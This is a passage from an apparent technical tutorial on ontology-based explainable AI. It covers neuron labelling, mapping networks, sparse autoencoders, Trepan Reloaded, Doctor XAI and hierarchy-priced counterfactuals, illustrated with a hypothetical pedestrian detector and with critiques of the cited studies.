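With 100,000 candidates, an error rate of 10% and 150 scenes, this is about 1.4%. With eight scenes, the formula gives a number far above 1, which guarantees nothing. Preferring short expressions helps because there are fewer of them, which makes $N$ smaller.

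The new examples should resemble the conditions in which the model will operate. Half of the eight scenes are misses because the engineers chose them that way. Suppose the detector misses a road user in only 5% of real scenes, and the description still covers every miss and a quarter of the successes. Its precision would drop from 80% to 17%, and its F1 from 0.89 to 0.30. The description could still point to a real weakness, but the detector would have handled most of the matching scenes correctly.

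Testing on new examples guards against descriptions that fit by chance, but not against those that fit because two features tend to occur together. Suppose the four missed scenes were all filmed at dusk and the other four in daylight. If the engineers add a class DuskScene, that single name describes the missed scenes perfectly. If the test fleet mostly meets parked vans at dusk, both DuskScene and the original expression may keep fitting new scenes for years.

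The other reply is to change the input and run the model again. The engineers could rebuild s1 in a driving simulator and vary the van and the light separately. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern:

| Version of s1 | If the van causes the miss | If dusk causes it | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| van, dusk | missed | missed | missed |
| van, daylight | missed | found | found |
| no van, dusk | found | missed | found |
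| no van, daylight | found | found | found |

The scenes in the two middle rows distinguish between the hypotheses, but ordinary recordings may contain few of either kind. Counterfactual explanations automate the search for changes that alter a model's output. CLEVR-Hans3 includes such a test, because the large cube has a random colour in its test images. The network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 71.2% on those images, which supports the suspicion, based on the learned rule, that the network relies on the colour grey. But the drop covers all three classes, which have different biases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cube's colour.

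Changed inputs have to stay realistic. Köhler and Heindorf's generated graphs show this risk, and a detector may likewise fail on a simulated child only because the simulated skin looks unrealistic. *Toward a neurosymbolic understanding of hidden neuron activations* (Dalal et al., 2026) applies the same kind of search to hidden neurons instead of outputs, using about two million Wikipedia-based classes, but it also starts from a correlation.

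A good pair for the carmaker to experiment on would be s2 and s5, because the ontology describes them identically, yet the detector missed the pedestrian in s2 and found the one in s5. The engineers could change s2 bit by bit until it looks like s5. The change that makes the detector find the pedestrian may show them which property their vocabulary lacks.

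## Connecting hidden neurons to ontology classes

Class expression learning can also describe the detector's hidden neurons. The engineers sort scenes by how strongly one neuron responds, rather than by whether the detector missed someone, and use the learned expression as that neuron's label. They can also start with a class from the ontology and train a small extra network to recognize it in the detector's activations.

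### Labelling a neuron

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, label a neuron in four steps:

1. Run the network on many images and record the neuron's activation for each.
2. Take the images with at least 80% of the highest activation as positives and those with at most 20% as negatives. Ignore the rest.
3. Search for a class expression that covers the positives and excludes the negatives.
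4. Collect new images that fit the expression and check that the neuron responds to them.

Suppose a neuron in the detector has these activations for the eight scenes:

| s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

The highest activation is 10, so s1, s2, s5 and s8 are positives, and s6 and s7 are negatives. Both "contains something behind a van" and "contains something behind a motor vehicle" fit all six. The two truck scenes, s3 and s4, could have separated these descriptions, but step 2 discards them because their activations are intermediate.

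Both labels may also be wrong. The annotators recorded a van only when it hid somebody, so their data cannot distinguish "there is a van" from "a van is hiding someone". A neuron that responds to every van would still get the label "contains something behind a van". Step 4 can reveal this error only if the new images include vans with nobody behind them.

Even a correct label would not explain the misses. This neuron responds most strongly in s5, where the detector found the pedestrian.

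### Results for one image classifier

Dalal and colleagues tested the procedure on a network that sorts photographs into ten types of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper. They tried six network designs and kept the most accurate, ResNet50V2, which classified 86% of the validation images correctly. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labeled the objects in each picture. The network was not trained on these labels.

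The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A program linked an object label to a class only if the two names were identical. Because the hierarchy was so large, the researchers used ECII, a fast learner, and recorded only which objects each picture contains. The neuron labels are therefore single classes or pairs, such as "road, car", and cannot express that one thing is behind another.

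One neuron received the label "cross walk". To check it, the researchers searched Google Images for that phrase and ran the results through the network. The neuron responded to 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%), but to only 29% of the pictures found with other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if the neuron responded to at least 80% of its pictures. (The paper's tables describe a response as an activation above 80% of the maximum, but a follow-up study gives the same percentages for any activation above zero.)

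For each confirmed label, they then ran a Mann-Whitney U test on held-out pictures, which ranks all the activations and tests whether pictures that fit the label tend to rank higher than the others. They repeated this with labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained to match pictures with text, and chooses labels from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive and negative pictures and named what distinguished the positive pictures.

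| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Passed the test | Different confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| class expression learning | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

Only 50 of the 64 neurons responded to any of the original pictures, so class expression learning produced a confirmed label for 40% of the active ones. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons, and one of its two failures appears to be due to a misplaced decimal point, since a z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the reported 0.164. The argument for class expression learning is therefore that its labels are more varied and detailed. Many of GPT-4's labels were "kitchen", "bathroom" or "living room", which are the network's own output classes. An engineer learns little from being told that a neuron in a bathroom classifier responds to bathrooms. ECII's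 label "flusher, soap dish" is more informative, although ECII also labelled two neurons "skyscraper", another output class.

The 80% rule is lenient because it ignores how a neuron responds to pictures that don't fit its label. A neuron that responded to every picture would pass with any label. The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a divided road) comes close, having responded to 96% of the pictures that fit its label and 85% of those that did not. It still passed the statistical test because its average activation was twice as high for the fitting pictures. The neuron labelled "building" failed the test, with average activations of 2.08 for fitting pictures and 1.81 for the others.

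*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses neuron labelling to examine whether classifiers of agricultural images depend on a picture's context.

### Neurons that respond to several things

If a neuron responds to central reservations but also to most other pictures, its activation is a poor indicator of what a picture shows. Such neurons are normal in neural networks because training does not force a neuron to represent only one kind of thing. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) addresses this problem by publishing an error margin with each label, which is the percentage of pictures without the labelled object that still activate the neuron above a given threshold.

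Raising the threshold lowers the margin. For "central reservation", the margin is 85% for any activation, 20% for activations above 40% of the maximum, and 3% for those above 60%. The neuron will also miss more real central reservations at higher thresholds.

Requiring several neurons to respond together helps too. These are the figures for "skyscraper":

| Neurons that must all respond | Skyscraper pictures, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% of maximum |
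|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Using three neurons instead of one lowers the share of real skyscrapers detected by four percentage points and nearly halves the false alarms. The researchers tried only groups of neurons with related labels, because 64 neurons allow $2^{64}$ possible groups.

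They then checked whether margins measured on Google pictures hold for ADE20K, using 1,050 photographs for which crowd workers had filled in missing object labels. In 72 of 132 comparisons, the false-alarm rate on ADE20K was significantly lower than the margin, so the margin was a safe upper estimate. In some others, the margin was far too low. For example, at activations above 20% of the maximum, the crosswalk indicator had a margin of 6.8% but a false-alarm rate of 16.4% on ADE20K. The paper also reports a pooled test with a very small p-value, but this test included only labels that had already passed individually, so a favourable result was almost guaranteed.

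More seriously, the paper misinterprets the margins. The "buffet" neuron has a margin of 12.4% above the 20% threshold, which means that 12.4% of pictures without a buffet trigger it. Dalal and colleagues wrongly conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are false. The share of false detections, which is what a user needs, is the share of triggering pictures that have no buffet, and it also depends on how common buffets are.

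Suppose a neuron in the detector is labelled "van" with a margin of 12%, meaning that it responds to 12% of images without a van, and that it responds to 80% of images with one. If 50 of 1,000 images contain a van, the neuron responds to 40 of those 50 and to 114 of the other 950, so about 74% of its detections are wrong. A safety manager who read the margin as the chance that a detection is wrong would underestimate that chance by a factor of about six.

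### Mapping networks

Sometimes a class is hard to find in one neuron but easy to find in the whole layer. In the first Dalal study, the neuron labelled "dishcloth, toaster" responded to 16% of the pictures that fit its label and 39% of the others, so the label was useless. Yet when the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on all 64 activations, these detected toasters in new pictures with 97% accuracy and dishcloths with 95%. The information was in the layer, spread over many neurons. (Or some of it was. Toasters are usually in kitchens, which the network had learned to recognize.)

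de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), start from the class instead of the neuron. They call the small network that they train for each class a mapping network. The main network stays unchanged.

They tested this on XTRAINS, a set of artificial images of trains. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and one with other shapes inside is a freight wagon. Three main networks each learned to recognize one type of train from 25,000 images, with about 99% accuracy. An ontology, which played no part in their training, defines the types. For type B it contains

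$$\text{TypeB} \equiv \text{PassengerTrain} \sqcup \text{LongFreightTrain}$$
$$\text{LongFreightTrain} \equiv \text{LongTrain} \sqcap \text{FreightTrain}$$

Each mapping network was either a single neuron or three layers of ten, five and one neurons. It needed 800 labelled images for training and 200 for choosing the best version. An ordinary image classifier trained from scratch on the same classes usually needed more labelled images to reach the same accuracy.

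De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected the main networks to encode mainly the classes that matter for their task. They call a class $C_1$ relevant to $C_2$ if, for general axioms $\mathcal{T}$ and some set of simple facts $\mathcal{A}$ about other things known of $x$,

$$\mathcal{T} \cup \mathcal{A} \not\models C_2(x) \qquad \mathcal{T} \cup \mathcal{A} \cup \{C_1(x)\} \models C_2(x)$$

and the enlarged set is consistent. FreightTrain is relevant to TypeB, for example, because a train known to be long can be shown to be type B once it is also known to be a freight train. Without the consistency condition, any class that contradicted $\mathcal{A}$ would count as relevant, since a contradiction entails everything.

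Mapping networks were generally most accurate for relevant classes. Whether a train has an open-roofed car is irrelevant to all three types, and no mapping network could detect it reliably. One exception was "long train", which is irrelevant to type C but could be detected from the type C network because most type C trains in the data happen to be long. So a mapping network can reveal a bias in the training data.

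The researchers also looked for the smallest set of activations that would do. Their search begins at the output layer and works backwards. At each layer it repeatedly drops the least useful 20% of the activations, retrains the mapping network and keeps the best set so far. These are some of the results:

| Class (main network) | Accuracy, all activations | Activations kept | Accuracy afterwards |
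|---|---|---|---|
| WarTrain (A) | 97.2% | 4 of 10,480 | 99.3% |
| EmptyTrain (A) | 99.4% | 2 of 10,480 | 99.4% |
| FreightTrain (B) | 95.2% | 1,247 of 10,464 | 94.9% |
| MixedTrain (C) | 94.8% | 14 of 10,608 | 97.5% |

WarTrain and EmptyTrain together make up type A, and a few activations are enough to identify each. Identifying FreightTrain takes over a thousand, so labelling neurons one at a time would probably miss it.

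To check that the mapping networks had learned the right thing, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite slid a grey square across each of 100 images and recorded where it changed each mapping network's output. They could make sense of the result in 94% of cases. Covering the passenger car, for instance, switched off the mapping network for passenger cars.

### Justifying an output

Once the mapping networks have produced assertions about an image, a reasoner can search for a justification of the main network's output. The mapping networks classified i1, an image of a type B train, as showing a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The justification consists of LongTrain(i1), FreightTrain(i1) and the two axioms above.

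De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite computed justifications for 1,000 images per network. For the three networks, all of an image's justifications were correct in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of images. A justification counted as correct if the mapping networks had output the right facts about the train, but the main network may not have reached its answer by those steps. The researchers describe the justifications as plausible accounts of how it might have done so, and compare them to the explanations people construct for their own choices afterwards.

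The engineers could train a mapping network for the detector on ∃contains.Child and run it on s1, where the detector found nobody. If the mapping network reports a child, the ontology entails that s1 contains a vulnerable road user. This contradicts the detector's output, provided the engineers have translated "nobody found" into an assertion. The mapping network's report would suggest that information about the child had reached the layers it reads, so the engineers could look for the fault in later layers. However, the mapping network could also report a child for the wrong reason, such as a school in the background. If it reports no child, the information may have been lost earlier, or the mapping network may be too weak to find it.

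Mapping networks of this kind classify whole images, so they have the same problem as the flat expression. A network trained on "contains a vulnerable road user" and another trained on "contains something behind a motor vehicle" should both give a positive output for s1, but also for s9, where no vulnerable road user is hidden. To distinguish the two scenes, the engineers would have to train a mapping network on the whole nested expression, using images labeled for that expression.

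### Learning the rule from activations

The trains ontology already defined the three types, but no axiom defines a miss. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, learn a definition instead. They run the mapping networks on a larger set of images and use the results as the facts about each image. The main network's outputs determine the positive and negative examples, and DL-Learner searches for a class expression. Fulde (2023), in a student review with the same title, reports 800 labelled images for each mapping network, 3,000 images for the search, and 1,000 for testing. The search uses only classes whose mapping networks are at least 90% accurate.

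With 11 candidate classes, the method recovered the ontology's definitions of types A and C and learned a slightly narrower definition of type B. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a talk on this work by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), reports that the learned definitions agreed with the main networks on 98.7% to 99.7% of images.

A further experiment tested whether the activations add anything to a search that uses only recorded labels. The researchers added four traffic signals to each image, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to detect whether any signal was on. A top signal was on exactly when a bottom one was, so a network could solve the task using either pair.

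When DL-Learner used the dataset's own labels, it always returned "a bottom signal is on". The top pair fits every image equally well, so this answer reflects how the learner breaks ties and contains no information about the networks. With facts from the mapping networks, the answers differed:

| Learned definition of "on" | Share of networks |
|---|---|
| a top signal is on | 22% |
| a bottom signal is on | 42% |
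| other combinations | 36% |

The carmaker has the same difficulty with vans and dusk, which also tend to occur together. Suppose mapping networks can predict dusk from the detector's activations with 97% accuracy, but can predict a road user behind a van with only 65% accuracy. The 90% threshold would leave only DuskScene in the search. This would be some evidence, which the labels alone could not provide, that the detector's misses have more to do with light than with vans. But the mapping networks may have used activations from the wrong layers.

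Fulde doubts that the method will work as well outside XTRAINS. The images are simple drawings, the main networks are almost perfect, and the quality of the learned definitions depends heavily on the accuracy of the mapping networks (the correlation was 0.82). Large networks may recognize thousands of things, too many for experts to label by hand. Fulde also objects that the 2022 paper has no strategy for choosing which activations to read. The backward search of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite is one such strategy, but it retrains the mapping network at every step, which could be slow for a large detector.

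### Does the network use the class?

A mapping network can detect a class from a neuron that has no effect on the output. For example, a small network might have two hidden neurons, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 when the image contains a van and 0 otherwise. The network's score for "road user present" is $1 - b$, and it reports a road user if the score is above 0.5. A mapping network that reads only $a$ detects vans with perfect accuracy, even though $a$ does not affect the output.

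We can find out by altering the activations and running the rest of the network. In an image with a van, both neurons are 1 and the network fails to detect the road user. Setting $a$ to 0 changes nothing, but setting $b$ to 0 raises the score to 1, and the network detects the road user.

In a real network, the signal for a class is usually spread over many neurons. If $x$ is the list of activations, the engineers can read the strength of the signal as a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and move it to a chosen value $t$ with

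$$x' = x + (t - w \cdot x)\, s, \qquad\text{where } w \cdot s = 1$$

Here $w$ is the direction for reading the class and $s$ is the direction for writing it, and the two can differ. In the tiny network, $w = (1, 0)$ reads vans perfectly. Writing with $s = (1, 0)$ changes only $a$ and leaves the output the same, so an engineer would wrongly conclude that vans don't matter. Writing with $s = (1, 1)$, the direction in which a van changes the activations, turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$ and reverses the output.

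*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns pairs of directions for this purpose in image networks. It suggests setting $t$ to either the average signal in images with (or without) the class or a value near the top (or bottom) of the observed range. The average is probably safer for the detector, because extreme activations could cause a failure that no real scene would cause.

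*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that changing one neuron rarely has much effect on a network's output, even when the neuron's label is accurate. In an experiment on 50,000 photographs, changing the activation of a single neuron associated with a visual concept hardly affected the network's confidence in the correct answer, but changing a whole vector of neurons for the concept raised it by about 20%. A comparison group of other changes had almost no effect, so the size of the change does not explain the increase.

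For s1, the engineers would lower the signal for "behind a van" to its average in scenes without vans and check whether the detector now finds the child. They should also try a random change of the same size. If the detector finds the child only after the targeted change, they have evidence that the signal helped cause the miss. Neither a good F1 score nor an accurate mapping network provides that evidence.

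### Classes the ontology lacks

All these methods can find only what the vocabulary contains, and how easily engineers would notice a gap depends on the method. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the learner random sets of five classes, its definitions agreed with the main networks on only 72.6% of images on average. One set was so unsuitable that the learner defined type A as "everything", which was right half the time. Engineers who saw such low agreement would have clear reason to suspect a gap in the vocabulary.

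A neuron's label can score well and still be wrong. Dalal and colleagues rank labels by coverage, the share of positives and negatives that an expression sorts correctly, and the best label for each of the 50 active neurons scored at least 0.96. One neuron's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of 87 new pictures activated the neuron. Coverage can be misleading when few pictures activate a neuron strongly. With 3 positives and 1,300 negatives, an expression that matches nothing has a coverage of 0.998. Only the test on new pictures reveals the problem, so engineers should always run it.

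A good fit doesn't show that the network uses the ontology's classes. Ferreira and colleagues repeated their experiment with two vocabularies, one about whole trains ("war train") and one about wagons ("has a reinforced car"). Average agreement with the main networks was about 99% for the first and between 94% and 98% for the second. Both vocabularies describe the networks well, but the networks may use neither. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite make a similar point about geometry. Two people can explain the same phenomenon in Cartesian or polar coordinates, even if neither system matches how they first understood it.

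### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding the network's own units of information before anyone tries to name them. As *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, it is a second network that turns a list of activations $x$ into a list of features $z$, usually a longer one, and then tries to reconstruct $x$ from $z$. One version is trained to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

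where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values. The second term makes it costly to use many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. A neuron that responds to vans and to glare may then separate into two features, one for each.

The four labelling steps also work for these features, with the feature's value replacing the neuron's activation, but published work that labels them with OWL classes is hard to find. Most research describes features in free text or by the words that activate them most, and some of these word lists would not fit any ontology class. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) arranges features in two levels. One top-level feature active for the word "Bayesian" responds most to words such as "Jacobian", "Dirichlet" and "variational", a group that a mathematician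 could probably name. Another responds most to "hli", "roso", "Ontology", "ufen" and "resolve", which have no obvious common meaning.

An ontology would allow labels to be checked against each other. If one feature is labelled "child" and another "pedestrian", the axiom Child ⊑ Pedestrian implies that the second label applies whenever the first does. But the penalty on $z$ is lower for one active feature than for two, so the autoencoder may learn to leave the "pedestrian" feature at zero for children. The label "pedestrian" would then be wrong, and "pedestrian who is not a child" would be more accurate. A program could find such cases by counting how often the two features are active together.

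Features without a matching class may be the most useful to the carmaker. If the ontology does not distinguish s2 from s5, but a feature is active in s2 and zero in s5, the engineers can look at other images that activate it strongly, identify what they share, and add a class for it. They would then have to lower the feature's activation in s2 and see whether the detector finds the pedestrian.

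## Using the class hierarchy in surrogate models and counterfactuals

Subclass axioms can also improve explanation methods that don't require an ontology. The class hierarchy can help choose the first test in a surrogate decision tree, define "similar" for methods that study a model's behaviour on similar cases, and find the smallest change that would alter the model's output for a counterfactual explanation.

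### Asking about general classes first

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, such as "Is the road user behind a truck?" In 1995 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced Trepan, a program that builds a tree as a surrogate for a neural network. Trepan generates new cases and uses the network to label them, so it has enough examples on the lower branches, where an ordinary tree learner runs short. It stops when almost all the cases on each branch have the same label, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

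At each branch, Trepan generally chooses the question with the highest information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. If a feature $X$ divides a set of cases $S$ into groups $S_1, \ldots, S_k$, the gain is

$$IG(X, S) = H(S) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{|S_j|}{|S|} H(S_j), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of cases in $S$ with label $c$. With two labels, $H$ is 1 when each applies to half the cases and 0 when all the cases have the same label.

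Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2020), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed this score to favour features that belong to general classes, because they expected people to understand general terms more easily. They measure how specific a class is by its information content:

$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log |\text{subConcepts}(X)|}{\log |\text{sub}(\mathcal{T})|}$$

Here $\text{sub}(\mathcal{T})$ contains every class expression in the ontology's general axioms, plus ⊤ and ⊥, and $\text{subConcepts}(X)$ contains those that fall under $X$, including $X$ itself. In their loan ontology, with 13 such expressions, Entity covers 12 and has an information content of 0.03, while LoanApplicant covers two and has 0.73. (The paper prints 0.04 for Entity, but the formula gives 0.03.) The new score is

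$$IG'(X, S) = (1 - IC(X)) \times IG(X, S)$$

If the ontology has no class for a feature, its score is 0.

For the traffic scenes, suppose the engineers keep the six subclass axioms and place VulnerableRoadUser, MotorVehicle and Hedge directly under ⊤. Leaving the disjointness axiom aside, $\text{sub}(\mathcal{T})$ has 11 members: nine class names, ⊤ and ⊥. MotorVehicle covers five of them (itself, Van, Truck, Car and ⊥), and Truck covers two. These are the scores for two possible first questions:

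| Question | Yes | No | $IG$ | $1 - IC$ | $IG'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a truck? | 2 missed, 0 found | 2 missed, 4 found | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Behind a motor vehicle? | 4 missed, 2 found | 0 missed, 2 found | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

The two questions have equal information gain, so Trepan would have to choose between them arbitrarily, while Trepan Reloaded would choose the one about motor vehicles. To grow a larger tree, either program would need the detector's output for invented scenes. For a loan model, the program can generate a new row of the table, but the detector needs an image, so the engineers would have to use a simulator.

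Confalonieri and colleagues tested their program on neural networks for two public datasets, one on loans and one on heart disease, with ontologies of 28 and 29 classes. Using the ontologies lowered average fidelity only slightly, from 92.7% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% for heart disease.

However, *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) warns that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions without relying on similar decision structures. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) compares two small loan trees that illustrate this, because they use different features but have almost the same fidelity. Trepan Reloaded used gender first because it is a more general class in the ontology than being married or self-employed. The ontology had no classes for credit history or education, so neither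 could appear in the tree, however much the network relied on them.

This is a problem for anyone checking the network for discrimination, one use the 2020 paper suggests. An auditor might overestimate the influence of gender because of its position in the ontology, and a rejected applicant would not learn that their credit history counted against them. The tree can also have a high average fidelity even if some branches copy the network badly. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about decision trees, uses a separate fidelity for each leaf, the end point of a branch.

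### The user study

The 2021 paper reports an online study with 63 volunteers. Of these, 34 worked with loan trees and 29 with heart-disease trees. Each domain had six trees, one from each program in three sizes. There were four tasks:

- Classification: use the tree to decide a complete case, such as whether a man with two children and a given income gets a loan.
- Inspection: judge a statement about the tree, such as "You are a male; your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan."
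- Comparison: look at two trees of the same size and rate which is easier to understand.
- Empowerment: say what a rejected applicant could do to change the decision.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Trepan and the second for Trepan Reloaded. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time | Confidence | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
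| Classification | 87% → 94% | 43 s → 24 s | 4.38 → 4.56 | 4.06 → 4.50 |
| Inspection | 78% → 90% | 28 s → 21 s | 4.10 → 4.36 | 3.83 → 4.20 |
| Empowerment | 49% → 67% | 117 s → 58 s | not reported | not reported |

The 2020 paper reports inspection times of 36 seconds without the ontology and 27 with it, but participants were about a quarter faster with the ontology in both versions. In the comparison task, participants found small and medium-sized Trepan Reloaded trees easier to understand. For large trees, the preference was significant only for loans. A regression analysis also found the improvement in empowerment answers only for loans.

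The improvements are large and consistent, but the study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the tree, so it did not measure whether participants understood the network. The participants were also an unusual group, since the researchers recruited students, friends and acquaintances, of whom 28 had a doctorate and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees.

There were also only six pairs of trees, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between individual trees. General classes may therefore not be the reason the Trepan Reloaded trees were easier. Leaving out the features that had no class in the ontology might have helped just as much. A third set of trees, without those features but with the original score, would distinguish the two explanations.

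### When a general class hides the detail

Suppose the engineers collect 100 more scenes. In 20 of them the road user is behind a truck, and the detector misses 18. In another 30 the road user is behind a van, and the detector misses 6. In the remaining 50 nothing hides the road user, and the detector misses none.

Splitting on trucks gives an information gain of 0.39, and splitting on motor vehicles gives 0.30. The modified scores are 0.11 for trucks and 0.20 for motor vehicles, so Trepan Reloaded splits on motor vehicles first. A later split can still separate trucks from vans if the tree has room for one. Otherwise, the safety manager learns that the detector misses 48% of road users behind motor vehicles, but not that the rate is 90% for trucks and 20% for vans.

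The score also depends on how finely the ontology divides each class. If someone adds three kinds of truck to the ontology, Truck covers more classes and therefore counts as more general. Its score rises to 0.24, just above MotorVehicle's new score of 0.23, so the tree tests for trucks first, even though the detector and the scenes are unchanged.

Sometimes no available feature, general or specific, fits the model's behaviour. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides by whether one number is larger than another. A decision tree that can only compare each number with a fixed threshold needs many if-then rules to approximate this comparison, and those rules are no more informative to a person than a network's weights. A new class, such as one for applicants whose debts exceed their income, would solve this problem.

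### Similar patients in Doctor XAI

The tree in Trepan Reloaded describes the whole model. To explain a single prediction, a program can fit a tree only to similar cases, which requires a measure of similarity. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) takes this measure from ICD-9, a hierarchy of diagnosis codes. It explains Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from the codes recorded at earlier visits.

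If a program only checks whether codes are identical, a broken hand is as different from a broken wrist as from food poisoning. Panigutti and her co-authors instead use Wu-Palmer similarity:

$$\text{WuP}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\, d(L, R)}{d(c_1, L) + d(c_2, L) + 2\, d(L, R)}$$

$R$ is the root of the hierarchy, $L$ is the lowest class above both codes (or one of the codes itself, if it lies above the other), and $d$ is the number of steps between two classes. In the traffic hierarchy, Child and Pedestrian have a similarity of 0.8, and Van and Truck have a similarity of 0.5. Van and Hedge have a similarity of 0 because only ⊤ lies above both.

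The method then has five steps:

1. Find the $k$ real patients most similar to the one in question. Replacing one code with another costs 1 − WuP, and adding or deleting a code costs 1. The program also aligns the patients' visits, since two similar histories may have developed at different speeds.
2. Create artificial patients from these real ones. The program picks a code at random and removes every code in that patient's history with the same prefix, which stands for a more general condition.
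3. Run Doctor AI on the artificial patients.
4. Turn each history into a row of numbers. A code scores 0.5 if it occurs in the last visit, 0.25 for the visit before that, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on, and the program adds these up.
5. Train a decision tree on the rows, and read off the conditions that the original patient meets.

One condition in the paper's example is that code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, has a score above 0.12, which means that the code occurs in at least one of the last three visits.

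Step 2 greatly reduces the number of possible changes. One patient in the paper has seven different codes, which a program could delete in $2^7 = 128$ combinations, but the codes have only three prefixes, which leaves $2^3 = 8$. However, a disease may have effects in other parts of the hierarchy, so deleting only the disease can create a patient with the complications of a condition they never had. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that how to generate meaningful artificial patients is an open question.

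They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. After they removed everyone with fewer than two visits, 7,499 patients and 4,880 different codes remained. They explained predictions for 1,000 patients in three ways. The table gives the average fidelity of trees trained on artificial patients, measured with F1:

| Real patients chosen by | Artificial patients made by | $k$ = 10 | $k$ = 30 | $k$ = 50 |
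|---|---|---|---|---|
| hierarchy | deleting related codes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| hierarchy | random values | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| shared codes | random values | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The full method did best throughout, but by only 0.01 with 50 neighbours. Most of the benefit seems to come from deleting related codes. When the artificial patients had random values, choosing the real patients by hierarchy raised fidelity for $k$ = 30 and lowered it for the other two values of $k$.

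Even this comparison may favour the hierarchy. The researchers tested each tree on artificial patients held back from training, and the pipelines produce different kinds of patient. If a history allows only eight combinations of deletions, many test patients may be copies of patients in the training set.

A second measure, "hit", compares the tree's predictions with the network's for the original patient. It was at least 0.98 for every tree trained on artificial patients. But Doctor AI's output covers 272 groups of diagnoses, and the researchers explained its top ten predictions. If hit counts agreement over all 272 groups, a tree that predicted nothing would score 0.96.

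The model was also weak. Its top ten predictions included 35% of the correct diagnosis groups, whereas repeating the patient's most frequent earlier groups found 38%. Panigutti and colleagues were not trying to build an accurate predictor, and an explanation can be faithful to a poor model, but a doctor reading the explanation would still need to know how poor the model is.

More recent work still compares patients by their diagnosis codes. *OC-Distill* (2026) uses an ICD tree with 14,870 nodes to train, rather than explain, a model that predicts risks in intensive care. *xMICD* (2026) instead compares codes by vectors learned from clinical data, because these can capture relationships between diseases that the hierarchy leaves out. For example, diabetes often damages the kidneys, but ICD lists diabetes and chronic kidney disease in different chapters.

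### Counterfactuals priced by the hierarchy

Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) illustrate counterfactual explanations with a rejected applicant who asks the bank, "What would I have to change for my loan to be approved?"

The smallest change to an image's pixels may be useless as an explanation, because the result can look identical to the original. *Choose your Data Wisely* (2023) presents a framework that measures the size of a change by its meaning. It measures the replacement of one object with another by the distance between their classes in the hierarchy, and a matching algorithm pairs the objects in two cases so that the total change is as small as possible. The nearest case with a different output provides the explanation.

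In s1, the detector missed a child behind a van. With the hierarchy above, Child is one edge from Pedestrian, and Van is three edges from Hedge (up to MotorVehicle, up to ⊤ and down to Hedge). An object without a partner can pair with ⊤, which amounts to deleting it. These are the costs of turning s1 into each scene where the detector succeeded:

| Found scene | Child becomes | Van becomes | Total cost |
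|---|---|---|---|
| s5 | Pedestrian (1) | Van (0) | 1 |
| s7 | Child (0) | Hedge (3) | 3 |
| s6 | Cyclist (3) | nothing (2) | 5 |
| s8 | Car (5) | Van (0) | 5 |

The program needs the matching to determine which object replaces which. Pairing the child in s1 with the van in s5, and the van in s1 with the pedestrian, would cost 9 instead of 1.

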